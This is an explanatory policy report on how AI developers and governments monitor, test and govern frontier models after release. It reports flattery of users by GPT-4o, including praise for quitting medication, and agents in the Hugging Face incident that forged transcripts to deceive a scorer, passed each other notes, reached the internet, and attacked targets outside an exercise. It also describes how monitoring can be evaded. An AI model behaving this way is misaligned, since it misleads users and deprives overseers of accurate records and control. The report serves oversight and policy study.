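### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear.

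OpenAI explained the cause on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, the new version had done well in automated tests of subjects such as mathematics and coding, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of the tests that decided the release measured it. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the expert testers' concerns and released the model.

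Users spotted the problem over the weekend and posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas, and one in which it congratulated a person for giving up their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the model. On Monday 28 April the company started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable.

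OpenAI made the first partial fix about three days after the rollout began and completed the reversal after about five. That is fast for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it was possible only because OpenAI had kept the old version ready to run. But five days is about 120 times as long as the hour in which OpenAI now hopes to detect and stop the worst behaviour in its own research.

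The episode gives qualified support to learning from use. The expert testers had warned OpenAI before release, so part of the failure was in how OpenAI weighed the evidence. It later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. The flaw was also easy to see, and the people who found it had good reason to post it online, whereas somebody who discovers how to get a model's help with a weapon will keep quiet about it.

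Withdrawal can get harder as people come to depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon brought the older model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A developer that may need to withdraw a model for safety reasons should expect similar protests, which may be strongest when the model flatters its users.

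### Testing again after release

The GPT-4o update kept the old model's name and changed how the model treated people rather than how much it could do. A rule that requires tests only for new models, or only after a large gain in ability, could easily have missed it. Developers therefore have reason to repeat tests at regular intervals and after any change to the weights, the standing instructions or the tools.

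Some of these repeats are routine. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure its defences still block them, and has a team on call around the clock to investigate new ones. Others check whether the original tests were any good. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. If a model passes the fixed tests but misbehaves in use, the developer learns that the tests need replacing.

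The developer should also test the monitoring. OpenAI runs its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, checks current internal traffic for anything they missed, and has people try to evade them. Recorded incidents are the easiest test, because the developer already knows what to look for.

Tests after release protect people only if a bad result leads to action. A developer can decide before release which results would make it narrow access or restore an older version, and keep that version ready. Otherwise it will have to decide when customers already rely on the new model.

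### What misuse reports count

Developers also publish reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since it began publishing such reports in February 2024, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Google's threat intelligence group reported in January 2025 that government-backed attackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly to speed up work they could already do.

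Anthropic has reported more serious cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got into a few of the targets, and Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. After detecting the campaign in mid-September, the company spent ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims.

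These cases show that monitoring can find and end real attacks, but that it may do so only after some have succeeded. They don't show what share of attacks the companies catch. If a company closes twice as many accounts this year as last year, it may have faced more misuse or improved its detectors.

Comparing the results of two separate detectors gives a rough estimate of how many harmful accounts both missed. Suppose one finds 40 harmful accounts, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second detector's 30 are a sample of all harmful accounts, and the first detector caught two thirds of that sample. If it caught two thirds of all harmful accounts, there were about 60. The two lists contain 50 different accounts, so both detectors missed about ten. The estimate will be too low if the same attackers evade both detectors, which is likely, but outsiders would still learn more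 from a minimum than from a count of closed accounts.

Companies have begun to report their models' misbehaviour as well as their users'. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary and separate from the deadlines that some laws set for reporting incidents. Other developers can test for the failures described in the reports, but OpenAI chooses which ones to report.

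### How response time changes the risk

Suppose criminals learn of a weakness in a model's safeguards. They make two serious attempts a day to exploit it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing lasting harm. If the developer takes six days to close the weakness, the criminals will have made 12 attempts. The chance that none causes harm is 0.99 to the power of 12, or about 89 per cent, so the chance of harm is about 11 per cent.

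In general, with *r* attempts a day, a chance of harm *h* for each and a response time of *T* days, the chance of at least one lasting harm is

1 − (1 − *h*)^(*r* × *T*)

| Time to respond | Expected attempts | Chance of lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| 1 hour | 0.08 | 0.08% |
| 1 day | 2 | 2% |
| 6 days | 12 | 11% |
| 30 days | 60 | 45% |

A fast response helps a lot, but the table's figures apply only if the developer notices every weakness. Suppose monitoring leads to a fix within 30 minutes for 90 per cent of weaknesses, and the rest come to light after six days. The average chance of harm is then about 1.2 per cent, nearly all of it from the weaknesses that monitoring missed. Cutting the response time from 30 minutes to 35 seconds would hardly change that figure, but catching 99 per cent of weaknesses would reduce it to less than 0.2 per cent.

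A developer that can already stop a model within an hour therefore usually gains more from widening its monitoring coverage than from stopping the model faster. The slow detection of the Hugging Face attack also suggests this.

The calculation also counts time from when the weakness opens. If the developer learns of the weakness only from the first attempt to exploit it, and the harm is immediate, even the fastest response comes too late to remove that attempt's 1 per cent chance of success. Monitoring helps most with attacks that take hours or days, because staff can interrupt them before they succeed.

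### Where monitoring runs out

Some harm cannot be undone, even with a quick response. OpenAI soon closed its model's unauthorised entry in the public training contest, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A better way to train a small model hurt nobody, but a working attack on a hospital's software or instructions for making a pathogen would also be impossible to withdraw once others had seen them.

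A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used or withdraw it. Even a developer that hosts its model may not have a full record of its use. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer does not store their requests, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. An automatic filter can still block these requests as they arrive, but an investigator who later learns of a new kind of attack cannot search those customers' old sessions for it. Without stored requests, a pattern spread over several weeks or accounts is especially easy to miss.

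Full records are also hard to use. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, some of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit tenfold. The investigators then had to consider whether those models were describing the other agents' behaviour correctly. Few outside groups could afford to do this for every serious incident.

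The records may also be false. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points to METR's finding that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries. All the forgeries it found were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reports that AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

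Henry proposes monitoring a model's internal activity as well as its written output. OpenAI now does some of this with activation probes, and internal activity would be harder for a model to fake than a transcript. But the tools are new, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, wrote that most existing techniques worked poorly on long tasks by agents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told METR that the main model involved was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers, so nobody could try these tools on it afterwards. A developer that withdraws a model after an incident should keep a restricted-access copy for investigators.

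## Fixed thresholds or periodic risk reports

A developer can promise in advance what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level, or it can publish regular risk assessments and defend its decisions as it makes them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved most of the way from the first approach to the second.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched each capability threshold with a set of required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards were not ready. Version 3 dropped that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the change mattered beyond Anthropic because 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

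### Two lists instead of one

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times since February. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list if other developers don't.

| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every leading developer |
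|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue convincingly that neither customers nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security at about RAND level 4 |
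| Could sabotage important work | Describe its abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk in risk reports | Argue convincingly that it will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, and keep and analyse records of all critical development work | Make a convincing argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the model itself |

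RAND, an American research organisation, grades how well a company protects its model weights. Security at level 4 should stop state-level thieves, and at level 5 it should stop even top-priority operations by the most capable of them.

Anthropic publishes its more specific goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress toward them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

The other new document is the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and the riskier internal ones. For each threat, Anthropic sets out its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains, and explains why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify that risk. The company must also explain any safeguards that changed since the last report and any roadmap goals it missed.

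### What still happens at each release

Anthropic still tests a new model and publishes a system card with it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must still approve the relevant decisions. If the company judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish a risk analysis for the new model. It has a similar duty, with a 30-day deadline, for some internal models.

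Other new models need not appear until the next risk report. Each report describes the situation on a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model released the day after the cutoff could go about seven months before appearing in one.

Anthropic still promises fixed protections against chemical and biological weapons. For the more advanced dangers, it has not specified in advance any result that would stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide what to do in response, and they normally inform the board afterwards.

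### Why Anthropic changed course

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had proved much less clear than it expected, as the conflicting biology results showed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy made this problem worse. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have been forced to stop developing new models, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that the model had not crossed it. He does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

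One decision that February shows why this worried him. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so outsiders lost little information at the time, but the company was no longer obliged to show that it had made the risk acceptable.

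Unclear thresholds are a weaker reason for dropping the pause than Anthropic suggests. When it couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold in 2025, it added the safeguards and carried on, which worked because the safeguards were a manageable burden. Pausing for a year on equally unclear evidence would have been a much greater one. But Anthropic could have kept the thresholds and required a less drastic response to an unclear result, such as a fixed delay or a board vote.

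Anthropic's second reason was that rivals would continue if it stopped. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that stopping alone on unclear evidence would make Anthropic look alarmist.

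That may be right, but the argument is weaker now than it was in February. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leaders of frontier companies called in September for slower progress, with outside evaluators as the first step. The call suggests that rivals might not respond to restraint by racing ahead, but it doesn't show that they would join a pause, because letting in evaluators is much easier than stopping.

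The third reason was that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgement that level 5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. This is a good reason not to promise level 5, but Williams and Freund point out that level 4 also moved from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. On his account, the safeguards are possible, but they require a slowdown that Anthropic is unwilling to accept alone.

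### Whether the old promise was binding

Critics object that a company isn't bound by a promise it can revise under pressure, because that is when the promise matters. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding.

The old policy always had an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The broader 2024 clause let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The commitment to pause had therefore depended partly on rivals for 16 months before version 3 made this obvious.

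Anthropic had also changed other requirements that it found hard to meet. A 2024 review found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then lengthened the testing interval. In May 2025, the same month it first had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covered. Anthropic disclosed and explained both changes, but they made the policy easier to follow.

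A promise may still affect what a company does even if the company can revise it. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic build strong filters against requests for weapons help, which required work from many teams that had other priorities. He thinks a public goal works best when it is difficult but achievable, and that the embarrassment of missing it can be enough of an incentive.

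The roadmap gives mixed evidence for this. In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A company can do both without yet making anyone safer. A more demanding goal, also set in February, was to build an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The result can be measured, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

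Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3 but came to view it more favourably. They think a company that cannot get its safeguards ready in time can pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still think dropping the promise makes a dangerous release more likely, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also suggest promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

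Their preference for honesty is persuasive if the old promise was empty. Karnofsky believed that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI briefly halted some of its work, partly because Astra's results came close to a threshold and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks under version 3, although no threshold required it. A threshold can apparently contribute to a pause but is not necessary for one, and neither case shows that a company would stop for a year.

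Anthropic could make its remaining promises more binding by making them slower to change. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If the company had to give three months' notice before loosening a rule, critics could respond while the old rule still applied.

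### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 3.4 includes three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated research. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

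| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
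| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments do not cover what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Amodei describes a world in which a sizable number of developers can build powerful AI, so Anthropic may rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second commitment does not apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to.

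The evidence is also hard to get, because companies know little about the models their rivals use internally. A careful company could do some good by publishing proof of its safeguards, which would make it harder for Anthropic to claim ignorance. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it announced that it might change its requirements if a rival released high-risk AI, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

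### Reasoning from marginal risk

These clauses are based on the marginal risk argument that one developer adds little to a danger that others already create. Whether this is true depends on the kind of danger.

| Invented case | Risk if all five continue | Risk if one stops | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals need one model, and any of the five will do | 10% | 10% | None |
| Each company has an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic accident | 9.6% | 7.8% | 1.8 points |

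In the first case, each developer adds nothing to the risk individually, yet together they create all of it. In the second, a company that stops removes nearly all of its own 2 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger for misuse of an ability that is already widely available than for accidents with a company's own models. It also doesn't apply to the first company to reach a new ability, because nobody else offers it yet.

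Even in the first case, a company that stops may persuade others to stop, and one that continues may push them to go faster. A calculation that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed leaves out both effects.

Anthropic has put some limits on its use of this argument. It must acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. If the argument helps justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must describe its competitors' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

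The approval rule is a real check because it takes the final decision away from the two executives who normally make it. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting an unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as a pause would. Readers might see only that the company had found a problem and released the model anyway.

### OpenAI and Google keep their thresholds

OpenAI's experience with Astra is evidence against part of Karnofsky's case. He feared that burdensome consequences would discourage a company from admitting that its model had crossed a threshold, but OpenAI classified Astra as Critical while the evidence was still open to dispute. However, OpenAI had kept more discretion than Anthropic. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. OpenAI had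 promised safeguards that would sufficiently reduce the risk, but it could decide what was sufficient after seeing the results.

OpenAI then began to rewrite its framework. Most of it dated from 2023, and by August 2026 models were reaching levels that had been only hypothetical when it was written, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wanted the new version to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. It did not give a publication date, and on 1 September it still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra.

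Anthropic and OpenAI therefore revised their rules as their models approached the highest levels. Anthropic dropped a promise about future safeguards, while OpenAI first added requirements for work already under way, including wider monitoring and stronger isolation. Outsiders cannot judge the rest of OpenAI's rewrite until they can compare the final text with the old one.

Developers also need people to test models against a threshold. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

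Google's April 2026 framework, which covers Google DeepMind, also keeps capability levels set in advance. It adds lower levels, which make it less all-or-nothing than Anthropic's old approach. But Google can still move an alert threshold after a model crosses it, which preserves some of the flexibility that critics dislike in version 3.

### A threshold for every laboratory

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed thresholds that would apply to everyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the post's two principles in a commentary with the same title. The limits would evolve, and developers could pass each successive threshold only after "demonstrating that sufficient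 safeguards are in place".

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the limits could rise as confidence in safety improves and people's abilities grow. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

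A language model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

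Perplexity is attractive because every laboratory could calculate it on the same unseen text. Laboratories would have to adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict. A larger problem is that perplexity can fail to reflect what a model gains from later training and tools. Two models could predict text equally well while only one could hack a browser, so laboratories would need the other tests to identify the dangerous one.

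A threshold could still stop a company that fails to show its safeguards work, so Downes is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But OpenAI has not specified the first threshold, the evidence needed to pass it, or who would review that evidence and could order a pause, so nobody can yet tell whether the rule would have stopped any model so far.

Although Anthropic and OpenAI have different policies for themselves, they want similar rules for the industry. Anthropic also recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Westover's objection to safety cases applies to both plans. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a dangerous model, and he expects the arguments to be so complicated that a common standard for them would be hard to write.

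### What outsiders can check

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier policy | Whether the company announced the required safeguards once it said a model had crossed a threshold | Whether the model had really stayed below the threshold until then |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | Whether reports arrive on time, how good the published reasoning is, and whether the company meets its goals | The redacted evidence, and the judgement that a new model is not significantly more capable |
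| OpenAI's current framework | The level OpenAI assigns to a model, and the test results it publishes | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google's framework | The capability levels, and changes to the published text | How far the company thinks a model is from the dangerous level |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Scores on a common measure, if laboratories publish them | Whether people can monitor the model well enough |

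Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more reasoning to examine than a statement that a model passed. But Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. In a full review, reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise anything as long as they protect confidential information.

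Anthropic has arranged several reviews before its policy required them. It also promises to commission a yearly check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Staff provide another check, since version 3.4 of the policy guarantees at least 200 employees access to the unredacted report. Earlier versions promised it to everyone with regular clearance.

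Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could check much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders with access comparable to an employee's, who would watch models during training, follow release decisions, talk to staff and verify that the company keeps its promises. Apollo Research argues that this is necessary because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Someone who tests only the finished model cannot tell whether monitoring covers every internal use, or what happens after an alert.

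In October, six people from METR started work inside Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The independence of METR's reports will depend on what Anthropic counts as sensitive. METR could help readers judge this by stating whether a redaction affected its conclusions, as reviewers of the risk reports already do.

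OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but thinks the pilot falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

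Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has some interest in the industry's success. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company they examine.

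Apollo Research, which hopes to do more of this work, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public. For example, if a company claimed to monitor every internal use of a model, an evaluator could look for uses that the monitors missed. If the evaluator found one, someone would still have to decide whether to stop using the model until the company fixed the monitoring.

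## What laws and governments require before and after release

Most of the rules described so far are rules that companies wrote for themselves. Governments have begun to add their own. Most of these require developers to publish their plans and report accidents, and very few let an official keep a model off the market.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the laws now in force. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so the Commission can hear about a model before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in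 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, but the safety chapter of the Code of Practice does so for companies that sign it. A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for the safety margin. It must bring in outside evaluators unless it has already shown a similar model to be safe or can't find anyone qualified. The company must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision by the time the model goes on sale. After that, it must keep monitoring the model and update the report.

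The company itself decides whether it has met this requirement for release. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before the model goes on sale. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can demand access to the model for its own tests and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act and these powers.

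The rules are weakest on internal use. The Code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development, but the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. A research model that nobody intends to sell, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, probably falls outside most of those duties.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far outsiders were involved. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

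*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules later.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that rule. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The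 audits begin in 2028.

None of the three states requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. The table compares what the two older state laws and the EU rules require when something goes wrong.

| Regime | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly, for models that also go on the market |
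| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Yes: the framework must cover it, and the company sends the state regular summaries of the risk |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes: the framework must cover it |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A $1 million fine would hardly affect when the company launches a leading model, although the embarrassment of a state lawsuit might.

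California can also fine a company for breaking its own published framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which should address critics' complaint that companies drop their promises when they become inconvenient. But it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a vague promise that is almost impossible to break, such as "we will weigh the risks carefully," to a specific one, such as "we will pause if a model scores above ten."

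### What the deadlines would have caught

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026 and disclosed it on 21 July. If every deadline in the table had applied and started on 20 July, a report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU Code's limit for security breaches, and 4 August in California. None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose the attack sooner.

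The more useful warning came in late May, when OpenAI staff saw agents leaving each other notes and reaching the internet. Nobody had been harmed, and probably none of these laws would have required a report.

Even the attack itself may not have been reportable in California. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also be reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A company's lawyers could dispute every part of that definition. Singer and colleagues say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report near misses in confidence would help with cases like this one, because the early signs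 of an attack are often harmless.

### Government testing

No American or British law requires developers to hand over a frontier model for government testing before release. Both governments rely on agreements instead. Companies have reasons to accept them: they get free expert help, improve their reputations, and may avoid stricter rules.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024, when it had a different name. Developers may fix flaws found in testing even if no one blocks a release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

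President Trump widened the arrangement on 2 June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Its most important request, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, is that developers voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment. The order requires no licence or clearance. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-making, runs classified benchmarks for the scheme, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

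It is harder to say what happens in practice. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* came out in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company that needs the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. A bad test result cannot formally block a release under the June order, but the government can use other laws to stop a model, as it did on 12 June, when an export-control directive stopped access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

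If there is a real licensing system, secrecy is a bad way to run it, because developers can't prepare for criteria they don't know and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing the level of computing or ability that triggers a review and keeping only the detailed tests classified. This seems sensible, since a list of hacking exercises might help an attacker or let a company train for the test, whereas a threshold such as "can attack a network without human help" would reveal very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith" when the public could be given verifiable evidence.

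Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more, and it sometimes gets deep access to models. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and it looked at how a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved in alignment tests. But companies grant this access by agreement, and the institute has no power to stop a release. Twenty-five days after Astra went on sale, the institute published its finding that the model had attacked targets outside a simulated exercise.

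Conner also asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could greatly affect the British institute, because the leading developers are American. The institute's work on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, shows that it still had access to some new models this autumn.

### The White House accord

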